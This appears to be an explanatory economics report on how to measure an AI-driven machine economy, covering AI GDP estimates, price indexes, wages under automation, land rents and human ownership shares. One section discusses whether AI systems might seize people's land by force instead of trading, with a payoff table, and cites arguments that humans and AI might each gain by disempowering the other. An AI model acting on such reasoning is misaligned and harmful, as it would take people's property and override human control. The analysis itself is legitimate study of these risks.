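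- for machine firms' purchases, 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 2% = 95.1%

Both figures describe the same year in the same country. Growth for the whole economy lies between them, at 24.5% if machine firms do 20% of the spending and 77.5% if they do 80%.

The shares also change from year to year as prices change. Suppose machine goods double again in the second year, human goods grow by another 2%, and the price of human goods stays the same. Growth in people's purchases then depends on how the price of machine goods changed during the first year.

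| Price of machine goods | Share of people's spending after a year | Growth in people's purchases in year two |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Down by half | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| Down by three-quarters | 2.5% | 4.5% |

In the bottom row, people's measured growth slows from 6.9% to 4.5% even though the quantities of both kinds of goods grow as fast as before. Machine goods have become so cheap that they have little weight in the average.

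In his September 2018 slides, Korinek says the machines' basket of goods should fall in price faster than people's because the things people buy take more human labour to produce. Machines would therefore face higher real interest rates as well as faster real growth. If machine goods halve in price and human goods stay the same price, people's basket becomes 2.5% cheaper and the machines' basket 47.5% cheaper. Somebody who lends $100 at 5% interest gets back $105, which buys 7.7% more of people's basket than the original $100 did, but twice as much of the machines' basket. A machine firm would therefore have a much stronger reason to save than a household offered the same interest rate.

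### An island of data centres

Korinek and McKelvey have tried to measure one side of the split with real data. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, but he did this research in his academic posts.) They call the GDP of their imaginary island "AI GDP". It equals the value of the AI services the island sells and the training it does, minus the cost of the electricity and labour it buys. Chips and buildings cancel out because they count as both imports and investment.

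AI companies publish little about how much computing they do, so Korinek and McKelvey start from projections of how much electricity AI data centres use. They combine these with each chip type's power draw and its share of all the chips in use to estimate how many hours the chips ran, then multiply the hours by the hourly rent for each type. For example, if a data centre used 1 million kilowatt-hours on chips that draw one kilowatt each, the chips ran for a total of 1 million hours. At a rent of $2 an hour, the computing was worth $2 million.

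For the United States, this gives $37 billion of computing in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Physical computing capacity grew faster than spending, roughly tripling each year, because newer chips do more for the same money. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from chip makers' sales, using largely separate data. They found that the two estimates roughly agree after allowing for the chip sales being worldwide.

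The rest of the calculation needs several assumptions. Half the computing goes to training and research, and the other half goes to running models for users, which AI researchers call inference. AI services sell for one and a half times the cost of the computing behind them. The engineers who build and run those services cost a tenth as much as the computing. The results, in billions of dollars, are:

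| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services sold | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Training, counted as investment | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| Electricity bought | −2.3 | −5.9 | −11.9 |
| Labour bought | −1.9 | −4.7 | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

In 2025 AI GDP was about as large as the revenue of US passenger airlines.

### From 145% to 2,600%

AI GDP in these money terms grew by about 145% a year. To turn this into real growth, Korinek and McKelvey needed to know how fast AI was getting cheaper.

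They used prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to many companies' models. They grouped the models by benchmark performance and tracked the price of the cheapest model in each group. Developers pay by the token, which is roughly a fragment of a word. At a given level of performance, the price per token fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens as it had a year earlier. But the models' answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as many answers, equivalent to a 94% fall in the price per answer.

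Spending on inference rose 2.4-fold in 2025. Multiplying this by 16 gives a 39-fold increase in real output. Training grew less, about ninefold, as physical computing tripled and better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given quality by about two-thirds a year.

Inference and training together grew by almost 2,300% a year. AI GDP grew faster, by 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025, because the electricity and labour that the calculation subtracts grew much more slowly. Price falls of 20% to 30% a year already count as extreme in official statistics for products such as semiconductors.

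At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 would be $31 trillion, roughly as much as the whole US economy produced. People and firms actually spent far less than that on AI, and they used so much of it because the price had collapsed.

Korinek and McKelvey also estimate that US GDP would have grown 2 percentage points faster in 2024 and 4 points faster in 2025 if all the quality improvements had passed into final goods. They call these figures upper bounds because nobody knows how much more a law firm or a drug company produces when its AI services improve.

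This figure depends heavily on the weights, as a rough calculation for 2025 shows. AI GDP was about 0.35% of US GDP in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. With the 2024 share as the weight, real AI GDP growth of 2,658% adds about 9 percentage points to US growth. At 2025 prices, the same growth adds less than 1 point. US statisticians would combine the two results with a geometric mean, which gives about 5 points.

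Most AI services are inputs to other firms' production, so they cancel out of GDP. Even when they don't, their prices fall almost as fast as their output rises. Korinek and McKelvey compare the island to a country that exports far more each year but gets less and less for each unit, a pattern economists call immiserizing growth.

Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that this already distorts the headline figures much. Economists once suspected that GDP was missing the value of the internet, but concluded that the error was too small to explain the productivity slowdown. They think AI could become a bigger problem because it may replace workers, whereas earlier technologies mostly helped them. Buyers would then compare an AI system's price with a worker's wage instead of the price of last year's model. If prices fell more slowly as a result, growth in capacity could start to appear in GDP, perhaps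 suddenly.

### How open the island is

The same figures give the openness ratio of the American AI sector. In 2025 it sold $164 billion of services and bought $23 billion of electricity and labour, so the ratio is

(164 + 23) / 251 = about 75%

This leaves out chips and buildings. They cancel out of AI GDP, but firms in the human economy still make and sell them, and every $100 billion of them would add 40 percentage points to the ratio. So this sector is far from separate from the human economy.

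The ratio was 76% in 2023 and 77% in 2024. Korinek and McKelvey assume that services, training and service labour are fixed multiples of computing costs, so only electricity and data-centre labour could have moved the ratio. The similar figures are therefore weak evidence of stability, because their method would not have detected a change even if the AI sector had begun to keep much more of its computing for itself.

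The equal split between training and inference matters most here. Korinek and McKelvey based it on anecdotal accounts, because AI companies publish almost nothing about it. Keeping their other assumptions and changing only the split gives these results for 2025:

| Share of computing used for inference | AI GDP | Openness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $233 billion | 50% |
| 50% | $251 billion | 75% |
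| 70% | $268 billion | 96% |

AI GDP changes little from the top row to the bottom, but the openness ratio nearly doubles. Real growth would change too, because inference grew much faster than training.

The ratio might also be too high, because it treats all AI services as sales to the human economy. AI laboratories use their own models in research, which would count as domestic use on the island. As AI does more of the work of developing AI, the ratio could fall quite far even if the AI sector had no robots or mines. The sector would then look more self-sufficient than it is, because it would still need others to make its chips and generate its electricity.

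### From benchmark scores to finished products

The 94% price fall is only as reliable as the benchmarks used to measure it. Soto, Thieu and Allen warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, that strong benchmark results don't necessarily mean a model can complete real tasks at work. They also point out that a better model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for a task, and that large companies may not pay the posted prices. Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest model at each level of performance, but many users choose a far more powerful model than they need. If a company always moves to the newest model, the price it pays may fall very little.

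The economics blog Conversable Economist adds that further gains in speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond a certain point. A law firm that can check contracts at a sixteenth of the old cost won't have sixteen times as many contracts to check. It may check some of them more thoroughly, but the extra checks are probably worth less than the first ones. A 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output therefore doesn't mean that AI's value to its users has risen as much.

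Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that value directly, as the amount consumers gain from AI tools beyond what they pay for them. It puts the gain at $116 billion in July 2025 and $183 billion a year later, an increase of 58%. That is very fast growth, but much closer to the growth in spending than to 2,600%. The estimate covers only consumers, whereas much of Korinek and McKelvey's AI output goes to firms.

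In software development, researchers can follow AI's effects from the first lines of code to the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the effect of using autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together.

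| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Software output grew by over 1,600% if measured in lines of code, but by 30% if measured in releases. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

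Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which makes one a poor substitute for the other. If finished software depends equally on code and human review, with that elasticity, doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The 94% price fall could therefore correctly measure the change in what an answer costs but be a poor measure of how much more people get done.

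The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where AI may help more. It also describes production that depends on people. A machine economy would have automated reviewers, and people's free time would not limit its use of new software. The fall from 1,600% to 30% is strong evidence against treating AI output as human gain today, but weak evidence about production that no longer needs people.

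Productivity figures for whole industries show a similar pattern so far. Soto and colleagues find faster productivity growth in the US industries most exposed to AI, but the trends in more and less exposed industries have stayed fairly steady. AI's effect is clearer in investment. Spending on software and computers contributed noticeably to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, although imports of computer equipment offset much of that contribution.

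### Food and string quartets

Benchmarks and prices can in principle be improved, but Trammell argues that real GDP has a problem that even perfect data would not solve.

In his example, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year, so real GDP does too. Then somebody invents string quartets. Musicians can give only 1% more performances each year. People can enjoy only so much food, so they spend a growing share of their money on music.

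| Share of spending on quartets | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 1.4% |
| Nearly 100% | about 1% |

Measured growth falls by four-fifths, even though food production grows as fast as before and people are better off because they now also have music.

Suppose people spend half their money on quartets for ten years, and then the quartets disappear. Real GDP rises by 34% over the ten years, compared with 63% if nobody had invented quartets, and it can only fall when the music stops. People end up with the same amount of food as in a world that never had quartets, but with a much lower real GDP. Real GDP therefore depends on the route an economy took as well as on what it produces now.

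This problem would disappear if everyone had the same tastes and divided their money in the same proportions, however rich they became. But people spend a smaller share of their money on food as they get richer, from nearly all of it for a starving person to almost none for a billionaire.

Trammell's earlier post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), gives a version with an AI breakthrough. At first there is one good, and output grows by 2% a year. Then full automation raises productivity by 30% a year and makes a second good possible. People already have enough of the old good, so all the extra capacity goes into the new one. After 14 years they have 66 units of the new good for every unit of the old. Then output of the old good starts doubling every year, and output of the new one stops growing. The old good is 1/67 of spending, so real GDP grows by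 100% / 67, or 1.5% a year. Without the new good, it would have grown by 100% a year.

New goods might often have this effect. Inventing more kinds of goods spreads researchers more thinly, so each kind improves more slowly. Producers also get better at making a good as they make more of it, and at first they make little of any new good. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can now open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, so these copies have no weight in GDP. Readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

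In the comments on the 2025 post, the reader Jess Riedel objected that this is essentially Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slow-growing goods to take up a growing share of spending. He attributed the surprising result to assumptions about what people want, and thought it had little to do with automation or new goods. He would expect advanced AI to produce rapid GDP growth if even some people had unlimited wants, such as exploring other galaxies. Trammell distinguishes his example from Baumol's effect, which requires an existing good that grows slowly. In his example, every existing good can grow arbitrarily fast.

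Riedel's objection matters a great deal for a machine economy. Trammell's examples leave out investment, so everything goes to consumers who eventually have enough food. Most spending in a machine economy would go to steel, chips and robots, and a robot factory that can use twice as much steel this year may be able to use four times as much next year. If machine goods made up 60% of GDP and their output doubled in a year, they would add 60 percentage points to growth at first-year prices, whatever happened to food and music. Flat GDP is therefore more likely if the machines mainly serve people. GDP could still stay flat in a machine economy if, for example, firms came to spend nearly all their money on a new kind of chip that was slow to make.

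Trammell thinks full automation will probably happen, and as a central case he expects growth to peak at millions of times today's rate. He bases this on how fast some animals reproduce. An octopus, for example, can have about 250,000 offspring in a year. But his middle range of estimates runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate, and he sees a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land or historical artefacts, holds GDP back before growth has risen tenfold. Overall, he gives even odds that growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate. These are personal judgements, and they range so widely mostly because he has little trust in GDP to track anything over such a change.

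### What to measure instead

Using fixed prices wouldn't help. John Wentworth, quoted by another commenter, had argued that we can learn almost nothing about AI from smooth GDP figures, because statisticians keep shifting the weights towards whatever hasn't become cheap. He preferred to value today's output at 1960 prices. Trammell replied with a hypothetical invention that makes caviar very cheap and a car that runs on it. GDP at the old prices would rise enormously because caviar used to be a luxury, but daily life would hardly change. The $31 trillion figure for AI GDP has the same weakness.

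Trammell recommends choosing a measure for each question:

- To see how fast civilisation is using up the resources available to it, he would track energy consumption.
- To see how well off people are, he would combine interest rates with the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from what people pay to reduce their risk of death. If people pay $1,000 on average to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, the value is $10 million.
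- To see how fast the world seems to be changing, real GDP might do reasonably well, because what people spend money on is a rough guide to what they pay attention to.

Energy use is a particularly useful measure for a machine economy. Robots and chips need energy whether or not anyone sells their output, and a collapse in prices doesn't change the number of kilowatt-hours they use. In *Making AI Count* (2025), Coyle and Poquiz suggest national electricity output as a guide to AI use, since statisticians already measure it well. But energy use understates growth when chips become more efficient. On Korinek and McKelvey's figures, the AI sector's electricity bill doubled in 2025, while its physical computing tripled.

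Other proposals would add separate accounts for AI and leave GDP as it is. Korinek and McKelvey offer their estimates of spending, computing capacity and quality-adjusted output as parts of a satellite account. Their policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), urges statistical agencies to start now. Official accounts began counting research as investment only decades after economists first proposed it.

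The newsletter Import AI, whose author works in the AI industry, welcomed the brief and compared its warning to seeing a shark beneath the surface. One reader replied that GDP is a trailing indicator, so it shows harm only after it has happened. He added that GDP already includes everything people buy, invest in or export, and asked what value AI could add that it misses. He is right that GDP isn't meant to forecast, but a government that plans ten years ahead, especially one that hopes to tax AI, also needs to know how fast AI capacity is growing.

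Price data would be one of the hardest parts of an official AI account. Highfill and colleagues write that government agencies don't yet collect prices specifically for AI products, and they expect the choice of prices to matter a great deal for chips and servers. Agencies do have a precedent for measuring research spending. In a 2019 survey by the US National Science Foundation, 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research, but the agency has not asked about it consistently since.

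The agencies also know little about who uses AI. Coyle and Poquiz note that surveys usually record whether a firm has adopted AI, not what it bought or how much it spent. The agencies have even less data on free services. In May 2025, only about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users subscribed to its standard paid service. Korinek and McKelvey's method accounts for free use better because it starts with computing, which includes the computing behind answers that companies give away.

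Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a "Generative AI Intensity Index", which could appear long before a full satellite account. AI companies already count the tokens their models process. They would convert these counts into a common unit, remove anything that identified a customer, and report totals by customers' industry and region. The index would need to correct for longer answers, since a model that uses twice as many tokens for the same job hasn't done twice as much work.

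Neither proposal would yet separate a machine economy from a human one. Both focus on what AI companies produce, but the openness ratio also depends on who buys that output and who supplies the inputs. AI companies could report how much of their computing they use for their own research, and statisticians could then classify sales of the rest by whether the customer relies on human workers. They would have to classify sales of robots, chips and electricity in the same way, because an account limited to AI services would leave out most of a physical machine economy.

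Any such account would also need to report its uncertainty. A review of Korinek and McKelvey's work, *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, treats their growth rates as signals of productive capacity, not as growth in GDP or welfare. It proposes publishing a range for each estimate. For the 2025 openness ratio, uncertainty about how much computing goes to training would alone justify a range of roughly 50% to 96%.

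## What people could still sell to machines

People can keep buying from a machine economy only if money comes back to them. Some could come from shares they own and some from taxes on machine firms. For the rest, people would have to sell something to the machine firms, and for most people that would be their work.

The usual argument that people could still sell to machines rests on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a job if doing that job means giving up less other work than it would for another producer. When two producers differ in this way, there are prices at which both gain by specialising and trading, even if one is better at everything.

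In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith imagines an AI that, with a fixed amount of computing power, can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A person produces only $200 an hour as a doctor and, say, $50 as an engineer. Together they produce $1,050 an hour if the AI works as the doctor and the person as the engineer, but $2,200 if they swap jobs.

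The human doctor keeps the job because computing is scarce. Suppose the AI's owner could rent as much extra computing as they wanted at $50 an hour, and a second AI running on it would produce $1,000 by seeing five patients in the time a human doctor sees one. Each visit would cost the owner $10, so nobody would pay the human doctor more than $10 an hour. Smith accepts this and argues that work will stay well paid only if something limits AI without limiting people. He thinks the supply of chips might do this, because the cost of a chip plant doubles about every four years.

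### Gains from trade and a living wage

In *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Pethokoukis (2022) asked whether comparative advantage would protect human work. Korinek replied that it guarantees an exchange that benefits both sides. People might still not earn enough from that exchange to live on.

If a machine can do an hour of human work with 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity at $0.10 each, and we ignore the cost of the machine itself, no firm would pay a person more than $1 an hour for that work. Eight hours would then earn at most $8. At 90 cents an hour, the firm saves 10 cents, and a worker who would otherwise earn nothing also gains. But if a day's food and housing cost $15, the worker can't live on the wage.

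More expensive electricity would raise this ceiling, but also the cost of living. Suppose $5 of the $15 pays for 50 kWh used for growing food, heating and so on, and the other $10 stays the same.

| Price per kWh | Daily wage ceiling, machine uses 10 kWh an hour | Daily wage ceiling, machine uses 5 kWh an hour | Daily cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $8 | $4 | $15 |
| $0.20 | $16 | $8 | $20 |
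| $0.40 | $32 | $16 | $30 |

With the less efficient machine, a worker could get by once electricity rose to about 33 cents per kWh. With the more efficient one, no price would be high enough, because a day's wage would buy at most 40 kWh and a day's living takes 50. In a lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says he expects wages to fall faster than energy prices, and notes that food takes a lot of energy to produce.

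The ceiling could fall quickly for office work. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a ceiling of $1 an hour would drop below 8 cents within a year. The ceiling for physical work would probably take longer to fall, because the energy a robot uses to lift bricks can't drop that fast.

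*On Comparative Advantage and AGI* uses horses to argue that the theory of comparative advantage covers who should do which job, not what anyone gets paid. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers have fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890, and by 90% in Europe. The theory also applies in Africa today, yet about a fifth of people there are undernourished.

Hiring people also has costs beyond wages that the simple theory leaves out. In an interview with Imas and Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that future firms would organise production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people, which would make people hard to fit in. Trammell agreed, and added that one slower or less reliable worker could lower the quality of the whole product. If managing a person cost $1.20 an hour in the example above, no firm would hire anyone, even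 for free.

### Wages in Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages once computing can do every kind of work and the amount of computing keeps growing. Each kind of work takes a certain amount of computing to replicate. People do best by specialising in whichever of their tasks would take the most, and if AI does that work too, then

wage = output per unit of computing × computing needed to replace the worker

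Suppose there are 100 workers, one unit of computing can replace each of them, and a unit produces $50,000 a year.

| Units of computing | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |
| 900 | $50 million | $5 million | 10% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $5 million | 1% |

In Restrepo's basic model, wages stay the same while labour's share of income goes to zero. Output eventually grows only in proportion to computing, so each unit of computing is worth no more than before. Smith instead expects AI's time to become ever more valuable as society gets richer, which would pull wages up. In a second version of Restrepo's model, AI also does scientific research. Better technology then makes each unit of computing more productive, which should raise wages too, but total output grows even faster, so labour's share still falls.

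People can't escape the ceiling on their wages by specialising in work that machines don't yet do. If the economy needs more of some kind of work to grow, a fixed number of people can't supply enough of it, so firms eventually use computing for it too. Restrepo compares this to trade between a large country and a small one, in which the large country makes both goods and sets their relative price. Other work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may stay entirely human because the economy can grow without more of it. But that work has to pay less than it would cost to automate, or firms would automate it.

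The limit could be a decade or more away. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain has, replacing all eight billion people would take between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power that exists today. Even if computing power tripled every year, as Korinek and McKelvey estimate it has in the American AI sector, it would take 10 to 15 years to reach that level. It would happen sooner if AI needed less computing power than a brain.

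Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose workers produced and earned an average of $40,000 a year before AI, and the AI economy paid them only $30,000. A group with the usual mix of skills could set up a zone without AI and produce an average of $40,000 each, as before. Total output would rise by $10,000 for every person who moved. In a competitive economy, people would take advantage of that gain, so the average wage couldn't settle at $30,000. Workers with particular skills could still lose a great deal.

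This seems to contradict the example of the worker on $8 a day, who could also leave and produce food and housing with other people, much as people do now. Both results can hold only if something scarce stops the worker from leaving. Restrepo says his argument assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. If production also needs land or energy, the people in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI could help expand the supply. He adds that wages and land income together would still rise, and that people own the land. That is true of people as a group, but tenants who own no land would not receive the land income.

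### Land, energy and minerals

Machine firms can't do without land, energy and minerals, so people could keep selling these the longest. But governments, companies and a minority of households own most of them. Owners also compete with one another, because a robot factory rarely needs one particular piece of land.

Cheap machine goods don't automatically make land more expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which people divide their spending among machine-made goods, something in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. Suppose people have $100 of income besides land rent, and always spend as much on land as on the third category.

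| Spending on machine goods | Total land rent |
|---|---|
| $70 | $30 |
| $60 | $40 |
| $20 | $80 |

When machine goods become cheaper, rents rise if people spend less on those goods in total, and fall if people buy so much more that their spending goes up. All of Song's buyers are people, but in a machine economy, mines, factories and power stations would need land too, which makes rising rents more likely.

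In the same model, the share of land a person can use is a weighted average of the share they own and their share of other purchasing power. In a town of 100 people, with equal weights, a landless worker with 1% of the other purchasing power can use 0.5% of the land. If the worker's share of that purchasing power falls to 0.1%, they can use 0.05% of the land, a twentieth of an equal share.

Technology can also make a scarce input less valuable. Song shows that owners of a fixed stock of computing lose almost all their rent if better methods let producers meet a fixed demand with fewer other resources, but keep that rent if the stock sets a hard limit on output. A copper deposit would be worth much less if machines learned to wire motors with something else. Land and energy in general would be harder to replace. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers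 taxing both, which could give a share of the income to people who own neither.

### Human company and human signatures

People also sell services that customers value because a person provides them. Everyone has some service of this kind to sell, since nobody else can provide their companionship. Imas calls this the relational sector and includes jobs that are mostly automated, such as a doctor's job when all that remains is explaining the diagnosis and supporting the patient.

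He and his colleagues tested this preference by asking people to bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, people offered much more if an artist had made it than if AI had. They offered a lot less for the artist's print when there were 500 copies of it, but the number of copies made no difference to their offers for the AI print. The extra value seems to come partly from a connection with one person, which would make it hard to sell to thousands of customers at once.

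As Patel pointed out, only people want a human barista, and people spend part of their income on machine-made goods, so money leaves the human economy and has to be replaced. Suppose landowners and shareholders receive $100 from machine firms, and everyone spends 60% of their income on services provided by other people. The first providers earn $60 and spend $36 of it on other people's services, and so on, until providers have earned $150 altogether. If everyone spends only 10% on such services, providers earn about $11. These services can therefore spread income from machine firms widely among people, but they don't bring more of it into the human economy.

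Trammell's central prediction is that the share spent on such services will stay negligible. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago, who might have expected people to buy all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy. Imas thinks nobody has the data to settle the question.

People could also sell work that the law reserves for them. Imas observed that a lawyer's client pays partly for somebody to take responsibility for the work, and that licensing rules keep people in some professions whatever machines can do. Governments decide which roles to reserve for people, and licence holders collect the income. Machines could do the work without the licence holders, so this income lasts only as long as the rules do. Trammell calls such rules "transitional" because he expects countries that let AI run more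 of their politics to outcompete the rest.

Permission to build is worth more, but its price is also limited. If a machine firm could open the same mine in another country for an extra $10 million, the first country can charge up to $10 million for a permit. If all countries agreed on a price, they could charge far more, though each would be tempted to undercut the others.

### A human economy next door

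If machine firms won't hire people, people could work for one another, as they do now. This is Restrepo's zone without AI. In the online discussion *Can Homo sapiens sustain an economy parallel to AI's*, one contributor suggests the Old Order Amish as the closest precedent, since they trade mostly among themselves and avoid modern technology. But Amish farmers have land, and the surrounding state protects their right to it. A parallel economy needs affordable land and energy, and machine firms would bid for both.

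Suppose a family could pay $2,000 a year for a hectare to grow its food on, and a firm could pay $20,000 to put solar panels there. A family that owns the hectare can stay, or lease it to the firm and buy food with the rent, but a family that rents the hectare has to leave. The human economy may be as productive as ever, but only people with land or secure leases can take part in it.

Smith now says that this is the real economic danger of AI. He thinks it is why horses lost out once the city land and human effort they needed had more profitable uses. He also cites cases where people lost out. Farm businesses take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s.

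He therefore wants laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy, and he expects most governments to act before people starve. In a physical machine economy, the laws would also have to cover mines, factories and power stations. These would create most of the demand for land, because robots and data centres make up only about 2% of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries.

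Protecting land early might reduce growth by surprisingly little. If a machine economy doubled every year and needed land in proportion to its output, it would run short of land only one year sooner if half of all land were kept for people. After that, the reserved land would become increasingly valuable to machine firms, and people would face growing pressure to sell it or change the law.

### Ants, mosquitoes and the option of taking

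People can sell to machines only if much more capable agents would bother to trade with them. Skeptics often point out that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this is because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would pay, not because ants have nothing to offer. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. An ant colony can move about 70 grams of food a day, more than the crumbs she expects there. Ants could also clean pipes or agree to leave our houses.

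AI systems can talk to people, so the communication barrier that prevents us from trading with ants wouldn't apply. But Grace concedes that ants can do many things we can't, while people may eventually have no skills that AI lacks. Even then, she writes, people could offer to move out of the way, and paying them to do so may be cheaper for AI than removing them by force.

In *Comparative Advantage and AI*, Simon Lermen objects that a much stronger party can take what it wants. More precisely, one commenter argues, the theory of comparative advantage implies that both sides do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone, but it doesn't rule out that one could do better by killing the other and taking its property.

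Suppose a group of AI systems gains $5 a year from trading with people. People's land would be worth $20 a year to them, and seizing it would cost them $300 once.

| Period | Gain from trading | Gain from seizing the land |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $50 | −$100 |
| 20 years | $100 | $100 |
| 40 years | $200 | $500 |

One commenter argues that patient AI systems would seize people's land unless something other than profit held them back. Another doubts that force would usually be cheaper than trade. This commenter argues that people would gladly supply mosquitoes with stored blood if mosquitoes could promise not to bite, because that would cost less than wiping them out, and that technology that makes extermination cheaper may also make trade cheaper. A third replies that people occupy a lot of land and that AI would bear the cost of removing them only once. History offers evidence for both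 sides, since European colonists traded furs and deerskins with Native Americans on a large scale but also took most of their land.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that without legal rights for AI, people and AI systems each do best by disempowering or destroying the other, even if this brings heavy losses. To make trade the better choice, Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. The two sides could then build up many small, repeated deals that both would lose by fighting. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether such AI systems would soon own everything. One of the two authors answered that much depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in making something. But a comparative advantage can be worth very little, as in the $1 wage example, and AI systems would then lose little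 by ending the trade.

### When the ablest agents bring no benefit

In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach a result in which people choose not to buy from AI at all. Agents in their model hold money and decide what share to spend on each seller and what share to spend on providing for themselves. They care about their long-run satisfaction per period, which depends on both how much money they end up holding and what each dollar buys.

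Suppose two agents have $100 between them. If each spends everything on the other, each holds $50 on average. If one stops buying while the other keeps buying, the one that stopped ends up with all $100. Buying is therefore worthwhile only if a dollar an agent spends on the other brings it at least twice as much satisfaction as a dollar it spends on itself.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two people, and assume that either AI agent offers every buyer more per dollar than either person does. The AI agents therefore never buy from people, and people never get back the money they spend on AI. A person who spends 1% of their money on AI each period has less than 1% of the original amount left after 500 periods. People do better by buying only from themselves and each other, so the AI agents bring them no benefit, however good the AI products are.

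The result depends on strong assumptions. The amount of money is fixed, and agents never change how they divide their spending. Only the long-run average counts, so decades of excellent medical care would be worth nothing if the money eventually ran out. Each seller offers one product of fixed quality, which leaves no room for comparative advantage. People own no shares in the AI agents. Cai and colleagues plan to add different products, a preference for earlier benefits and a growing money supply.

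The most important assumption is that prices never adjust. In the electricity example, a machine firm would hire a person who charged 90 cents for an hour's work rather than use a machine that cost $1 to do the same work. The assumption that people always offer less per dollar is reasonable only if hiring them costs more than their work is worth, as when managing a person costs $1.20 an hour.

People in the model are no worse off than they would be without AI, because the model contains no land or energy for them and the AI agents to compete over. If it did, the AI agents would have a reason to buy from people who owned land, and everyone else would pay higher rents.

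## Whether people would keep owning the machine economy

Cai and colleagues assume that people own no shares in the AI agents. If people did own shares, dividends could return the money they spent on AI, so people wouldn't need to sell the machines anything.

The economist Robin Hanson has defended this hope for many years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he writes that if machines took over every kind of work, wages would fall too low for most people to live on. But people who owned land, or businesses that built or supplied machines, would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. He thinks "any small part of this wealth" should be enough to live on comfortably.

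The machines in his main scenario are software copies of human brains, and most of them stay poor. Copying a worker costs little, so competition among the copies lowers their pay until it covers only energy, spare parts and rent on a tiny body. Bryan Caplan restates the argument in *What the Future Holds*: people would live far above subsistence because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots would have only their wages.

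### A smaller share of a larger fortune

The human ownership share is the fraction of the machine economy's wealth that belongs to people, directly or through funds and governments. It falls when people's wealth grows more slowly than the total. People's wealth grows at the rate of return it earns, minus the fraction they spend, so

growth of human share = return on people's wealth − fraction spent − growth of total wealth

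Suppose the machine economy grows by 60% a year, close to Binder's rate with building delays, and people earn 60% a year on their wealth and spend 4% of it. (These rates compound continuously, like Binder's.) Their share of the machine economy then shrinks by 4% a year and halves in about 17 years, but their wealth grows by 56% a year and doubles in about 15 months. Sahil Sharma reaches this result in *Growth Without Us*.

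For somebody who starts with $50,000, the first ten years look like this:

| Year | Wealth | Yearly spending | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $2,000 | 100% |
| 5 | $822,000 | $33,000 | 82% |
| 10 | $13.5 million | $541,000 | 67% |

This person's absolute wealth determines how many machine-made goods they can buy, but their share of total wealth matters more for buying anything in fixed supply, such as land. If land prices rose in step with the machine economy's total wealth, the person could buy 18% less land after five years and 33% less after ten, despite being a millionaire.

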